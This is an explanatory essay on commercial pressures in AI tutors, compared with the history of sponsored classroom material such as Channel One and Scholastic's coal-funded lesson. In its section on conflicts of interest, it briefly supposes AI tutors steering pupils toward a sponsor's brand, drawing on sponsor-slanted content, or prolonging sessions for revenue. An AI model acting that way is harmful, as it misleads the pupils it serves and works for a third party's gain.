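# Commercial incentives in AI tutors and the precedent of sponsored classroom content

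## How AI tutors and sponsored classroom materials are paid for

An AI tutor is a program that explains a subject to a learner, asks questions and gives feedback on the answers. It runs on a language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies to what a user types. Some schools buy AI tutors for their pupils, and many pupils use a general chatbot at home for the same help. In both cases, someone other than the pupil usually pays to run the program.

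Schools have dealt with outside money in lessons for more than a century. *Colonizing Our Future* (2000), by the education professor Alex Molnar, describes an 1890 handout on primary and secondary colours that a paint company wrote for school art classes and used to promote its own products. Lessons, videos, kits or software that a company or trade group pays for or writes, and that schools get free or below cost, are usually called sponsored educational material. A sponsor is a company that pays, in money or goods, to put its product or its view before pupils. AI tutors raise the old question of whom a lesson serves, and they make it harder to answer because they write a new lesson for each pupil.

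### The parts of an AI tutor

A typical AI tutor has four parts, and different parties often control them.

A developer such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic supplies the language model, having chosen the training text and trained the model to answer some requests and refuse others. A smaller company that sells tutors will usually rent the model and pay by the amount of text it processes. The operator, meaning the company or school that runs the chatbot, writes the system prompt, a set of instructions that the chatbot receives before the conversation and that the user usually does not see. The operator may instruct the model to offer hints instead of finished answers, or to keep to seventh-grade mathematics. Many tutors also have a lesson library of textbook pages, worked examples and question banks, which may come from the operator, a publisher or the school. The operator normally keeps a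 pupil record of the learner's class, past answers and usual mistakes, within any limits set by the law, the school's contract or the home user's settings.

When a pupil asks why the seasons change, for example, the operator's software searches the library for relevant passages and takes the necessary details from the pupil record. It sends these to the model with the system prompt and the question. The software may screen the model's reply for unsuitable content before displaying it. The pupil sees only her question and the answer.

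Printed material is easier to trace to a sponsor than an AI tutor's content is. *Captive Kids*, Consumer Reports' 1995 survey of marketing in American schools, described a hypothetical girl working through a nutrition kit from a food company. She could easily name the sponsor, because its logo would be on every component, but she might well miss the slant in the information. A slanted passage in a tutor's library, or a line in its system prompt, may have no logo.

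### School tutors and home chatbots

*AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* (August 2026), by the SCALE Initiative, a research group at Stanford University, separates general-purpose AI tools from tools built for teaching. It describes general-purpose tools as answering questions and generating content, and as depending on the user to start each exchange. The commercial arrangements also differ. When a school buys a tutor, it signs a contract, usually pays a fee, and can negotiate what happens to pupils' data. A pupil who opens a general chatbot at home deals with a company that is often both developer and operator, on terms the company wrote for all its users. The company's money may come from subscriptions, from investors or, in ChatGPT's case, partly from advertisements. The two categories overlap, since schools also buy accounts on general chatbots.

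Buyers of either kind have little evidence for judging quality. The strong results in tutoring research, learning gains of three to more than 15 months, come from live human tutors. The SCALE Initiative's brief treats AI-led software as promising for extra practice but finds that it does not yet have comparable evidence. It adds that results depend as much on how teachers and parents fit the software into a child's work as on the software itself. Williamson, Molnar and Boninger (2024) found in *Time for a Pause* that compelling evidence for tutoring chatbots was scarce, while companies and investors promoted them heavily. If a school cannot easily measure what pupils learn from an AI tutor, it is unlikely to notice a modest commercial bias in the tutor's examples or a design that prolongs sessions.

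### Who pays for a sponsored lesson

By the 1990s, sponsors were hiring specialist firms to write lessons and distribute them to teachers, who paid little or nothing. One firm, Lifetime Learning Systems, promised clients that their "product or point of view becomes the focus of discussions in the classroom." According to Consumer Reports, Reebok was spending about $2 million a year as sole sponsor of a weekly physical-education programme, and local companies could pay for a school's supply of science videos for $1,600 a year. Schools that handed out bags of product samples for another firm received no payment.

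In this arrangement, the sponsor is the customer and the teacher distributes the material. Molnar concluded that the firms judge a lesson first by whether it meets their corporate client's objectives, because they have to keep their clients satisfied, and that a teacher who uses the lesson promotes the aims of a third party whose interests may conflict with the children's.

### Conflicts of interest and six commercial pressures

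A conflict of interest exists when someone who should serve the learner also gains from serving another party, whether or not they act on it. In 1929, members of the National Education Association (NEA), an American teachers' organisation, agreed in a code of ethics that teachers should not tutor pupils from their own classes for pay, according to the magazine Time. The rule makes sense even if every teacher is honest. A teacher who sells private lessons to his own pupils has a duty to the whole class but earns income from a few families, so he gains if the ordinary lesson leaves something to explain in the paid one. Even if this never affects his teaching, parents cannot be sure of that, and perhaps he cannot either.

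Sponsors with something to sell do not always bias a lesson, and bias can appear without a sponsor asking for it. Dole, a food company, paid for nutrition software that Consumer Reports judged unbiased and free of commercial content. The publisher Enterprise for Education insisted that its clients did not dictate content, but the reviewers found its booklet on global warming, whose sponsors included a utility, biased towards the fossil fuel industry.

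In an AI tutor, money can create a conflict of this kind in at least six ways. The examples are hypothetical.

- Advertisements beside answers: a pupil asks for help with an essay on nutrition and sees a paid notice for a breakfast cereal under the reply.
- Instructions to favour a sponsor: the system prompt tells the model to recommend one brand of calculator whenever a pupil asks which to buy.
- Sponsor-written lesson content: an oil company supplies the library's unit on climate, and the tutor takes its explanations from there.
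- Use of pupil data: the operator uses a record of a child's trouble with algebra to sell her parents a revision course.
- Gifts that build lock-in, which is dependence on one supplier because switching has become costly: a company gives a district two free years, by the end of which the teachers' lesson plans and the pupils' records all sit in its system.
- Revenue tied to use: a company that earns more from longer sessions has a reason to keep a pupil chatting after she has understood the topic.

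A single deal can combine several forms of payment. Around 2000, a company called ZapMe! offered schools computers and web access. In return, it wanted to advertise to pupils, collect data on their web use and use school premises after hours (Molnar, 2001, *Corporate Involvement In Schools*). The venture failed. Gifts can also serve a company's interests without any advertising. Apple donated 9,000 computers to California schools in 1983, after Steve Jobs had lobbied the state for a tax credit on such donations. *The Commercial Transformation of America's Schools* (Molnar and Boninger, 2020) connects that gift with Apple's later free coding lessons, which teach a language geared to Apple products. Williamson and colleagues expect AI to deepen this kind of dependence, with districts tied to an expensive "stack" of corporate systems and money moving from teachers to vendors. They made this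 forecast in support of a call for schools to pause adoption.

### The arguments over commercial money in schools

Supporters of letting companies pay argue first that free kits and advertising money fill a real gap in school budgets. Consumer Reports estimated that American districts spent an average of $5,378 per pupil in 1992–93, only about $145 of it on books and materials. New York City spent $44 of its $7,918 per pupil on instructional materials. Several teachers said their allowance for extras, once $400 or $500 a year, had shrunk to a fraction of that or disappeared. The president of an agency that put billboards in school cafeterias and restrooms told Consumer Reports that principals had cried when he handed them their money. Supporters add that children already see advertisements everywhere, and that companies know things about their own fields that textbooks leave out. They also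 trust teachers to recognise a slant and work around it, or to use it in a lesson on propaganda.

Whether sponsorship brings schools much money depends on what it is compared with. Colorado Springs District 11 raised $140,000 in 1996–97 by selling advertising space on its buses and in its hallways to 29 companies. Molnar calculated that this came to about $4.35 a pupil, in a district that had to cut $4.8 million from its budget in 1999. According to NEA News' *Commercialism in Schools* (2015), advertising brings schools little revenue. But the money probably mattered more to principals than a comparison with the whole budget suggests. $4.35 is about a tenth of the $44 that New York spent on materials, so a small payment can earn a sponsor considerable gratitude and some influence.

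Opponents argue that pupils are a captive audience because the law requires them to be in school. They add that pupils tend to trust what a teacher gives them, so a product that arrives through the school carries the school's endorsement. Marketers agreed, and they charged for that endorsement. The president of the company that distributed the sample bags said his method worked because of "an implied endorsement from a trusted institution." Consumer Reports, which wanted schools free of all advertising, also objected that free materials often go straight to individual teachers, bypassing the committees that review textbooks for balance and commercial content.

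These two arguments are largely about different questions. One depends on what the money buys. The other is that a school has no right to sell attention that the state compels pupils to give, which would apply even if the advertisements paid for a new library and no pupil ever bought the cereal. Evidence about revenue or harm can therefore settle only part of the disagreement.

Both arguments change somewhat when the lesson comes from an AI tutor. Pupils are as captive as they are in a classroom if a teacher assigns the tutor as homework, but not if they choose to use a chatbot at home and can close it. The strongest practical defence of sponsored handouts, that teachers will catch any bias, is much weaker for AI tutors. It assumes that a teacher reads the material before the class does, which is impossible when the program writes each reply on the spot for one child.

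### The 1929 survey of sponsored materials

American educators first investigated sponsored classroom content nationally in the late 1920s. A 1928 Federal Trade Commission inquiry had shown that gas and electricity companies were spreading propaganda for private ownership of utilities through the schools. Time reported accusations that the companies had bribed teachers and changed textbooks to influence how pupils would later vote. In November 1928 the NEA appointed a committee of ten teachers, headmasters and deans, led by Edwin Broome, the superintendent of Philadelphia's public schools. Time's *Indoctrination of Youth* quoted Broome as saying at the outset that schools should teach children "how to think, not what to think," and should not use material that seeks to advertise or to bring profit to anyone in the community.

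The Committee on Propaganda in the Schools had to find out what propaganda schools were receiving from companies, governments or other organisations, and what policies schools had for dealing with it. According to Molnar, the committee surveyed 489 people, mostly city school officials, and reviewed the laws and policies of state education departments. Its members also interviewed groups of teachers, visited schools and studied the advertisements that offered sponsored materials.

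The 1929 report identified three ways in which such material could interfere with teaching, all of which concern a school's ability to govern its own lessons. American schools chose their curricula locally, so each school or district had to check every offering for accuracy and fairness with its own, often limited, resources. Large amounts of unsolicited material from well-funded outsiders weakened the control that elected school boards were supposed to have over what children learned. Sponsored programmes also took time from an already crowded course of study. The survey asked officials what material had arrived and how they handled it, so it could not show whether pupils came to believe the utilities or buy their products. Its sample was drawn mainly from city officials, which makes it weak evidence about rural schools.

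The committee's advice was milder than Broome's opening remarks. According to Molnar and Boninger, it told schools to avoid letting outside parties run contests or present only one side of a debate, and to have education authorities vet outside speakers before they addressed a class or assembly. Later guidance was softer still. In handbooks published in the 1950s, two professional associations warned teachers against accepting sponsored content uncritically but advised them not to reject it outright, and replaced the word "propaganda" with "free materials." An NEA survey of its members in 1976–77, answered by 1,250 teachers, suggested that about half of American teachers used material from industry. In 1990, a group of educators met in Wisconsin and drew up the Milwaukee Principles, which accepted corporate involvement but ranked company interests below those of students, teachers and schools.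 Several national education groups endorsed the principles, but they were voluntary, and by then Channel One, a daily news programme with commercials, was already signing up schools.

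## Channel One: classroom television news paid for by advertisements

Channel One was a daily news programme with commercials that American schools showed in class to pupils in grades 6 to 12. The media entrepreneur Christopher Whittle tested it in a few schools in 1989, launched it nationally the next year, and sold it in 1994 to K-III Communications, later renamed Primedia. Channel One's advertisers bought time next to a lesson on something else, as a company does when it advertises beside an AI tutor's answer. Sponsors of free lesson kits, by contrast, paid for lessons that carried their message.

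### What the contract required

Each school signed a three-year contract. According to Consumer Reports, the company then installed a satellite dish, wiring, two central video recorders and a 19-inch television in each classroom, free of charge. It kept ownership of the equipment, maintained and insured it, and took it back from any school that left. In return, the school promised to show the programme on 90 percent of school days and in 80 percent of its classrooms.

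Early each morning the company sent that day's programme by satellite to the school's recorder, and staff could watch it before the pupils did. The school then played all 12 minutes at a time it chose. Ten minutes were news and features, and two were commercials or public service announcements. The school could use the televisions as it liked for the rest of the day.

Channel One's income came from the two minutes of advertisements it showed each school day. A commentary in Education Week (1993) put the price at $157,000 for half a minute, or $628,000 a day. Two years later, Consumer Reports put the half-minute price at $194,000. Campaign for Commercial-Free Childhood's *Advocates for commercial-free schools cheer as Channel One signs off* (2018) quotes Joel Babbit, a former president of the company, on what advertisers were buying: "kids who cannot go to the bathroom, cannot change the station."

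The viewing quota allowed Channel One to sell that audience to advertisers, but it also took away teachers' decision about whether to show the broadcast. Marilyn Harris, who taught German at a Nashville high school, told Consumer Reports that the television had come on by itself during her class, and that she then learned she was to stop teaching for 12 minutes every day. Americans for Tax Reform, a lobby group that defended Channel One, replied that schools and teachers could skip an unsuitable broadcast and parents could withdraw their children, and that hardly anyone had done so in ten years. This may show satisfaction, but it would also be expected of schools that had promised to meet a quota.

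### Which schools signed up

The company reported an audience of about eight million pupils in 350,000 classrooms and 12,000 schools, and said it was in 40 percent of American high schools. Opponents disputed the numbers. In September 2000 The New York Times reported that it was in about 25 percent of middle and high schools, though part of the gap may come from counting different sets of schools. Outsiders had no way to settle the dispute. Sawicky and Molnar (1998), in *The Hidden Costs Of Channel One*, reported that Primedia had refused to tell them how many schools it served in each state. They noted that a company has an incentive to overstate how much pupils watch when it sells advertisements, and that schools expecting criticism have an incentive to understate it.

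Even an accurate count of pupils would not show how many were paying attention. *Channel One Struggling in Shifting Market* (Borja, 2005) described a Virginia classroom where the few pupils who came in halfway through the news mostly ignored the screen and talked.

The offer appealed most to schools with little money. A University of Massachusetts study cited by Consumer Reports found Channel One disproportionately in high-poverty communities and communities of colour, and least often in wealthy ones. Fairfax County in Virginia, a district of 166,000 pupils, turned it down in the 1990s. Robert Spillane, then its superintendent, told Borja that the district refused because his social studies teachers thought the programme added too little to the curriculum to justify the interruption, not because of the commercials.

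### What viewers learned and what they wanted

Pupils who watched Channel One learned some news from it. Drew Tiene wrote a 27-question quiz based on two weeks of broadcasts and gave it to 303 viewers and 216 non-viewers at four Midwestern junior high schools. His study appeared in *Channel One* (1993), an article for ASCD, an American association of educators. Viewers answered 60 percent correctly and non-viewers 52 percent, a difference of about two questions. The quiz favoured viewers because eight questions came from the programme's own features on natural disasters and on teenagers in television. The gap was smaller on the news questions, and Tiene thought this was because every other channel also covered the main story of those weeks, the collapse of Soviet communism. He did not report testing either group before the broadcasts.

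Bradley Greenberg and Jeffrey Brand's account for ASCD describes their study of Channel One's news and advertisements in two pairs of Michigan high schools, matched on income, racial composition, test scores, spending and other features. One school in each pair showed Channel One. They questioned 373 pupils in those schools and 454 in the others, testing their knowledge of the news twice and their responses to advertising once. Viewers knew more about the stories Channel One had covered but were no more interested in news generally.

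For the advertising questions, Greenberg and Brand first logged every product advertised over four weeks.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Rating of the five most advertised products | Viewers rated all five higher |
| Brand a pupil would buy in eight product categories, with no names given | Viewers chose advertised brands more often, by 4 percent on average and 9 percent for trainers and mints |
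| Recent purchases of 12 advertised products | No difference |
| Materialism score, from five statements such as "When I watch commercials, I usually want what is being shown" | 17.3 for viewers, 16.0 for non-viewers |

Chance alone would rarely produce the difference in materialism, but the difference is small, at 1.3 points on a scale from 5 to 35. The researchers also acknowledged that they had not measured the pupils' attitudes before the schools began showing Channel One, so the viewers may have been slightly more materialistic all along. Matching the schools makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because with only four schools, a local difference in fashion or shops could produce a gap of this size.

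*Commercials in the classroom* (1994), Brand and Greenberg's journal article, covers the same 373 viewers and 454 controls, so it is not independent confirmation. Its summary mentions effects on behaviour, but none of the specific findings it lists goes beyond intentions to buy. Many non-viewers had probably seen the same commercials at home, which would shrink any difference between the groups. According to Hamilton College's *Commercialism*, a 1995 comparison of schools with and without Channel One, by Theresa Tozzo-Lyles and Kim Walsh-Childers, found no difference even in pupils' likelihood of buying the products. The studies give fair evidence that the commercials made pupils like the brands somewhat more, but no good evidence that pupils bought more.

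A three-year study that Whittle's company funded might have provided better evidence, but its researchers did not have permission to examine the advertising, according to Greenberg and Brand. A company that pays for an evaluation of its own product can exclude awkward questions, and a school that reads only the results may not notice the omission.

### Media-literacy lessons as a remedy

Some educators hoped to use the commercials as teaching material. A commentary in Education Week (1993) argued that Channel One could help pupils learn media literacy, the skill of working out who made a message, why, and how it persuades. Some pupils could have benefited from such lessons. ASCD's *Manipulated Kids* (1995), which reports on 200 teenagers in rural Missouri, quotes a ninth-grader who believed that star athletes paid for the commercials they appeared in. Greenberg and Brand found that the teaching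 goals for Channel One covered the news but not the advertisements.

Austin, Chen and colleagues (2006), in *Benefits and costs of Channel One in a middle school setting*, tested media-literacy lessons as a remedy with 240 seventh- and eighth-graders in Pullman, Washington. All the pupils watched Channel One. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive no lesson, a factual lesson, or the same lesson in a more emotional style, and measured the results only afterwards.

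On average, pupils remembered 3.5 advertisements and 2.7 news stories from a week of programmes. Taipei Times (2006) reported that this was 11 percent of the advertisements and 13 percent of the stories, which implies that the week contained about 32 advertisements and 21 stories. The advertisements took up at most ten minutes of the hour broadcast that week, so pupils remembered far more advertisements than stories per minute of airtime.

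Pupils also reported buying an average of 2.5 advertised products in the previous three months. Judy Harris, the company's chief executive, objected that they "weren't in an isolation box" and could have been following their friends or other advertising. The experiment could not rule this out, because it had no comparison group of pupils who did not watch Channel One.

The comparison between lessons is stronger, although its effective sample is smaller than 240. *Channel One and Effectiveness of Media Literacy* (Austin, Pinkleton and colleagues, 2006) describes what appears to be the same experiment and reports that the researchers assigned 15 whole classes to the three conditions. Pupils in the same class share a teacher and talk to one another, so their answers are not fully independent.

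Both styles of lesson made pupils more sceptical of advertisers. Pupils who had a lesson also remembered more of the news and, according to Washington State University's *WSU health researchers consider TVs in classrooms*, more of the advertisements. These results are compatible, because pupils can remember a commercial without believing it. A pupil who has just learned to ask who paid for a commercial, and how it is meant to make her feel, has to watch it closely to answer. Watching closely helps her remember it, while the answers give her reasons to doubt it. The researchers did not test this explanation step by step, but it fits the improvement in news recall, since closer attention would help pupils remember the whole broadcast. Recall is therefore a poor measure of whether an advertisement has worked. The lesson could still backfire if pupils remember the brand after forgetting their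 doubts, and a single round of measurement could not detect that.

A study of third-graders offers some evidence that the effects can last. According to *Latest Approaches to Preventing Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism*, children who watched a video about how advertising works were less drawn to the people in alcohol advertisements and less likely to choose alcohol-related products and toys. These effects were still present three months later. However, the children were younger, and the most effective video dealt with one kind of product.

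Erica Austin advised schools that keep Channel One to train their teachers in media literacy and to require lessons that refer to the programme. Her co-author Bruce Pinkleton warned that the training would not entirely remove the advertisements' effects. The lessons also take class time beyond the programme's 12 minutes. They depend on pupils being able to see the advertisement, and pupils could not see a line in an AI tutor's system prompt that favoured a brand.

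### What schools got in return

Elias Chamorro, a principal in San Jose, defended Channel One. He said the deal had given his school 104 networked monitors that it could not normally have afforded, and that the programme was many pupils' only source of news. Of the 39 teachers in Tiene's survey, 66 percent thought the advertisements were worth putting up with for the equipment and programming, while 18 percent strongly objected to them. The company pointed to its many awards, including a Peabody, one of the main American prizes for broadcasting. Defenders also said it refused advertisements for tobacco, alcohol, firearms and gambling.

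Critics replied that the programme contained less news than schools supposed. The sociologist William Hoynes analysed 36 broadcasts from 1995 and 1996 and found that news filled no more than 58 percent of the air time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Classroom News Program Derided by a Pair of Studies*. The rest went to advertisements, a quiz, music, promotion and chat between the presenters. Only a fifth of the news time covered recent political, economic, social or cultural stories. A liberal media watchdog coordinated the study. Jeffrey Cole of the University of California, Los Angeles, who had also examined the programme, judged it as good as network news. Schools could also get news without commercials. CNN offered one such programme free but did not supply televisions. ASCD's *Response Channel One Asking the Wrong Questions* reported that more than 10,000 schools used it.

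The company also claimed that 99 percent of schools renewed. In 2005 it told Borja that 200 to 300 of its nearly 12,000 schools left each year. If contracts still ran for three years, only about 4,000 schools came up for renewal each year, so the true rate was closer to 93 to 95 percent. That is still high, but a school that left would lose a television from every classroom, so the renewal rate reflected schools' dependence on the equipment as well as their opinion of the news.

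### The estimate of $1.8 billion a year

Sawicky and Molnar tried to put a price on the class time that schools gave up. Their calculation has four steps.

1. American public schools spent $6,331 a pupil in 1993–94, not counting buildings and debt. Spread over the school year, one minute of teaching every day cost $19.05 a pupil.
2. Twelve minutes a day therefore cost about $229 a pupil per year, or 3.6 percent of teaching time.
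3. The company claimed 8.3 million viewers, and 94 percent of them had been in public schools in 1993. Multiplying 7.8 million pupils by $229 gives about $1.8 billion.
4. Commercials took up a sixth of each programme, so their share was about $300 million.

For an average public secondary school, the yearly cost came to $158,000 for the whole programme, including about $26,000 for the commercials. By comparison, the rental value of the equipment was estimated at $4,000 a year. That estimate came from rounding the equipment's price up to $20,000 a school, assuming it would last ten years, and doubling the yearly depreciation.

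Americans for Tax Reform objected that no school had spent an extra dollar because of Channel One. It argued that teachers' salaries and heating bills would have been the same without the program, so the cost to taxpayers was zero. (The group's paper at one point calls a Channel One report "our story", which suggests that some of the text came from the company.) The argument is correct about budgets, and Sawicky and Molnar had themselves said that a school could not turn the 12 minutes into cash, but it fails as a way of valuing school time. By the same reasoning, a school could replace any lesson with a cartoon at no cost, since the teacher's pay would not change.

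The estimate is better understood as what the public paid for the time. Whether pupils lost that much depends on what they would otherwise have done, and several of the assumptions are weak. Sawicky and Molnar counted a broadcast on every school day, although the contract required only 90 percent. Correcting this alone lowers the total to about $1.6 billion. The audience figure came from a company with a reason to inflate it. Some schools showed the programme in homeroom, the short registration period, when little teaching took place. *The Cost of Channel One in One Alabama Middle School*, by Obligation, Inc., a group that campaigned against Channel One, answers that taxpayers pay for homeroom minutes too. They do, but that does not show that pupils missed a lesson. Some of Sawicky and Molnar's other choices lowered the estimate, since secondary schools pay their teachers more than primary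 schools do and the calculation left out the cost of buildings.

The largest problem with Sawicky and Molnar's estimate is the value it gives the news. They declined to judge the programme's educational worth, yet set its market value at zero because CNN's was free. A free alternative limits what a school should pay for a programme, but it does not make the programme worthless to pupils. Because CNN's news would also have taken up class time, it is fairer to compare the commercials, which CNN's programme did not have, with the equipment, which CNN did not supply. On those terms, schools gave up about $26,000 of time a year for $4,000 worth of televisions. The exchange would break even only if the commercial minutes were worth less than a sixth of average school time.

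Counting the hours of commercial-free educational videos that Channel One also sent schools could reverse that result. Americans for Tax Reform valued the videos at $36,000 a year for each school. If a school would have bought them at that price, what it received was worth more than the class time spent on commercials, though still far less than the full 12 minutes. But few schools that could not afford televisions are likely to have had $36,000 a year for videos.

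### Bans, a Senate hearing and the loss of advertisers

New York was the only state that kept Channel One out of its public schools. Its Board of Regents, which oversees education, reaffirmed the ban in 1993. California tried to ban the programme and failed, but later passed a law on school contracts for electronic products that carry advertising. The 1993 Education Week commentary estimated that Whittle had spent $2 million on lobbying in the two states.

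Elsewhere, districts and schools made the decision. The San Jose school board decided that the commercials were harmful and ended the broadcasts at Chamorro's school, which had been the first in the country to sign up. After pupils in Fargo, North Dakota, held a sit-down protest, their high school moved the programme to before the start of the school day and made it optional. The Salem-Keizer district in Oregon kept the programme, let pupils opt out and lengthened the day by 12 minutes at schools that showed it. Gary Boyes, a father there, sued in 2003, arguing that the state constitution barred the district from making his children watch commercials. He lost, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2005.

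Senator Richard Shelby, an Alabama Republican, spent more than a year pressing for a hearing. When the Senate education committee held one in May 1999, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly both testified against Channel One. The committee did not seem to share their alarm, according to Education Week's *Nader, Schlafly Lambaste Channel One at Senate Hearing* (1999). The chairman praised business partnerships with schools, and another senator disliked a soft-drink commercial but thought the news "very good." Shelby also proposed an amendment against using federal money to buy advertisements from companies that market to schoolchildren. *Are Schoolchildren for Sale to Advertisers*, an article on Schlafly's website, points out that several federal agencies were buying advertisements on Channel One at the time.

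Opponents also wrote to the advertisers and had more success with them than with the Senate. Kraft and Kellogg withdrew in the early 2000s, and in its annual report for 2004 Primedia attributed the loss of some advertisers to concern about obesity. Channel One's advertising revenue fell from $44.7 million in 2003 to $39.1 million in 2004. By then, companies could reach teenagers through the internet and many more cable channels, and the televisions that had attracted schools were getting old. In the first nine months of 2006, advertising revenue fell by almost another 28 percent. Borja (2006), in *Media Conglomerate to Drop Channel One*, reported that Primedia attributed this drop partly to the loss of government advertising. The company decided that year to give up the network.

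Later owners kept Channel One going with a smaller audience. The publisher Houghton Mifflin Harcourt bought it in 2014 and broadcast the last programme in May 2018. The company attributed the closure to Channel One's fit with its other products and the return on its investment. In *The Demise of Channel One News* (2018), published by the National Education Policy Center, the researcher Faith Boninger gave more weight to decades of criticism. The two explanations are compatible, because the obesity campaign made school commercials less attractive to food companies just as cheaper ways to reach teenagers appeared.

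Boninger also described how, in its last years, Channel One replaced some of its open commercials with segments that looked like news but promoted films and their stars. This is native advertising, which is made to look like the content around it and is harder for pupils to recognise or for teachers to time.

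## Lessons written or paid for by companies

A company that pays for a lesson, and not just for a commercial beside it, can influence what pupils learn about the subject. Its writers can state something false, omit something relevant, frame a problem so that someone other than the sponsor seems responsible, or choose a topic that suits the sponsor and treat it accurately. False statements are the easiest to check. Reviewers of sponsored lessons have found more omissions and slanted framing than errors.

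### Ratings of sponsored kits in 1995

Consumers Union estimated that corporate-sponsored teaching materials were reaching 20 million American pupils a year by 1990, Education Week reported. For *Captive Kids*, its 1995 follow-up, Consumer Reports spent more than a year collecting examples from companies, trade associations and non-profit groups with substantial corporate backing. It gathered over 200 and rated the 111 that came with a teaching guide, because it took a guide as a claim that the material belonged in the curriculum. Of these, 77 were kits, packets or posters, and the rest were contests and reading-incentive schemes.

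The raters judged whether the information was accurate, complete and objective, and how commercial it was. The material could name a sponsor as its source, for example, but a name that became part of the lesson counted against it. The raters used two sets of voluntary guidelines and consulted the organisation's ecology and nutrition experts.

Nearly 80 percent of the 77 kits contained biased or incomplete information, and more than half were commercial or highly commercial. Only a few contained significant inaccuracies. Kits made by independent developers or co-sponsored by an educational association were not reliably better.

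Procter & Gamble's *Decision: Earth* was among the worst. It taught pupils that disposable nappies were better for the environment than cloth ones, but did not tell them that Procter & Gamble, the country's largest maker of disposables, had paid for the study behind that conclusion. It also taught that clear-cut logging "mimics nature's way of getting rid of trees." A Kellogg's kit on breakfast presented fat as the only thing to consider when choosing a food and did not mention the sugar and sodium in cereal. An insurance industry foundation blamed risky drivers for high premiums. Some sponsors did better. DuPont's kit on waste stressed using less and repairing things, while five other waste kits presented recycling as the main solution.

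The 80 percent figure needs some care because Consumer Reports was campaigning for schools without advertising, and its own staff chose and rated the kits. The kits were not a random sample, and the organisation acknowledged that they might not include even a majority of the programmes on offer. The study left out material from interest groups with no obvious corporate backing and did not rate ordinary textbooks, so it cannot show how much worse sponsored kits were than the alternatives. The figure also combines "biased" kits with "incomplete" ones, although any free poster will leave something out.

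The descriptions of individual kits are stronger evidence than the percentage, because anyone with the Kellogg's kit can check whether it mentions sodium. Later writers have sometimes made the findings sound worse. Molnar and Boninger reported that the vast majority of the materials were highly commercial, educationally trivial or both. Consumer Reports had not rated the materials' educational value, and only guessed that many would fail if it did.

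### Scholastic's coal lesson

One of the kits in the 1995 report was *Power from Coal*, from the American Coal Foundation, the coal industry's non-profit arm. The kit stated that "the earth could benefit rather than be harmed from increased carbon dioxide." In 2011, the same foundation was paying for an energy lesson that did not mention greenhouse gases.

Scholastic, a large publisher of children's books and classroom magazines, produced that lesson, *The United States of Energy*, for fourth-graders. The most detailed account is Bigelow's article *Scholastic Inc* in Rethinking Schools, a teachers' magazine that campaigned against the material. Bigelow quotes the foundation's director, who said it partnered with Scholastic because four out of five parents knew and trusted the brand. Scholastic mailed the lesson to 50,000 teachers in nine states and 16,000 classroom subscribers to one of its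 magazines, and emailed a link to another 82,000 teachers. These figures do not show how many teachers used the lesson.

The packet had three lesson plans, a large map of American energy production, worksheets and a family activity. According to the map, half of the 50 states produced coal, America had 27 percent of the world's coal resources, and coal supplied half of the country's electricity. A flow chart led from a clean miner to a bright generator and showed no smokestack. One worksheet had six research questions, the last on the benefits of an energy source and none on its disadvantages. Bigelow found no mention of mining damage, toxic waste, mercury or the climate. CNNMoney (2011) also found no discussion of pros and cons in the lesson plans.

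Rethinking Schools published Bigelow's article on 11 May 2011 and began a letter-writing campaign with other groups the same day. By early afternoon, more than 1,500 people had signed letters. The New York Times reported the criticism the next day and ran a hostile editorial on 13 May, the day Scholastic announced that it would stop distributing the lesson. *Scholastic Gets Heat for Materials Backed by Coal Group* (Robelen, 2011) quotes the letter that Scholastic's chief executive, Richard Robinson, then wrote to the newspaper. Robinson conceded that the company had not been "vigilant enough as to the effect of sponsorship." He admitted that sponsorship might make readers doubt the information, but he did not admit that the information was one-sided.

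The foundation's chairman, John Nils Hanson, did not apologise. He replied that the programme covered every form of energy that generates electricity, including wind and solar, and that educators had had a chance to review it. The map did show other sources, but with the drawbacks of every source omitted, the main thing left to compare was how much of each the country has, and it has far more coal.

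In July, Scholastic announced changes to all its sponsored material. In *Statement from Scholastic Chairman, President and CEO, Richard Robinson*, Robinson promised stricter editorial checks and a Partner Review Board to vet sponsors and give final approval to content. He expected about 40 percent fewer sponsored programmes that year. He also defended the practice, saying that schools need both private and public support and that teachers had praised most of the programmes. Robelen (2011), in *Scholastic to Scale Back Corporate-Sponsored Materials*, reported that campaigners welcomed the changes, though they had wanted Scholastic to refuse all teaching materials paid for by for-profit companies or by trade groups that promote business interests.

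The board had five seats, for a teacher, a school administrator, a curriculum editor, a child psychologist and a parenting expert. It had no seat for a specialist in the subject of a lesson, which is a weakness because Consumer Reports had needed its ecologists and nutritionists to notice what the kits left out.

### What a fact check misses

The coal lesson shows that an ordinary fact check can miss what a lesson leaves out. A checker would compare each statement on the map, such as the number of coal-producing states or coal's share of electricity, with official statistics, and might correct a rounded number or ask for a date. Even Bigelow, a hostile reader, did not dispute any of the figures. In his subtitle, he accused the curriculum of lying "through omission."

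To find an omission, the checker needs a second document that lists what a fair lesson on the subject would contain. In this case, Scholastic had supplied one itself. The teacher's guide included a table matching the lessons to national standards, and the first standard was that different types of energy have different advantages and disadvantages. Anyone who compared that line with the worksheet would have seen that half of it was missing. (The claim to meet the standard was therefore doubtful, and a checker could have caught it by treating it as a fact to verify.)

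Readers can find a lesson's framing by asking who in it is supposed to act. In the take-home activity, families worked out how much energy they used and how to save money by using less. The advice was sound, but it addressed parents and children only as customers with a bill to reduce, and it included no actions for power companies or lawmakers.

Judging the choice of topic requires looking at what else a class might have studied and where it goes next. Scholastic recommended almost 40 organisations to teachers who wanted to know more, including the American Coal Council and the World Coal Institute but no environmental groups.

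The American Coal Foundation's two kits also suggest why fact checks may become less useful over time. A critic could quote and dispute the 1995 sentence about carbon dioxide. The 2011 lesson contained no such sentence, which left critics less to quote, whether or not the foundation intended that. An AI tutor's reply can likewise be accurate but one-sided because of what it omits. Detecting this requires tests that compare what the tutor includes for different products or companies.

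### Alcohol lessons funded by drinks companies

The most careful study of sponsored health lessons is *Distilling the curriculum* (van Schalkwyk, Petticrew and colleagues, 2022). It examined three programmes on alcohol for schoolchildren, all from organisations that had received money from the alcohol industry. *Smashed* is a play with lesson plans. *Talk About Alcohol*, from a British charity called the Alcohol Education Trust, has a 116-page manual for teachers. *Drinkaware for Education* was a set of lessons from Drinkaware, another British charity.

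The researchers collected the materials from teachers and websites between 2017 and 2019. Two of them read everything separately, and each drafted a coding frame, which is a list of themes with the passages that belong under each. They looked at how the materials defined the problem, what solutions they offered, whom they held responsible, and which harms and influences they mentioned. They added unexpected themes, agreed on a joint frame through discussion, and then reread all the material using it.

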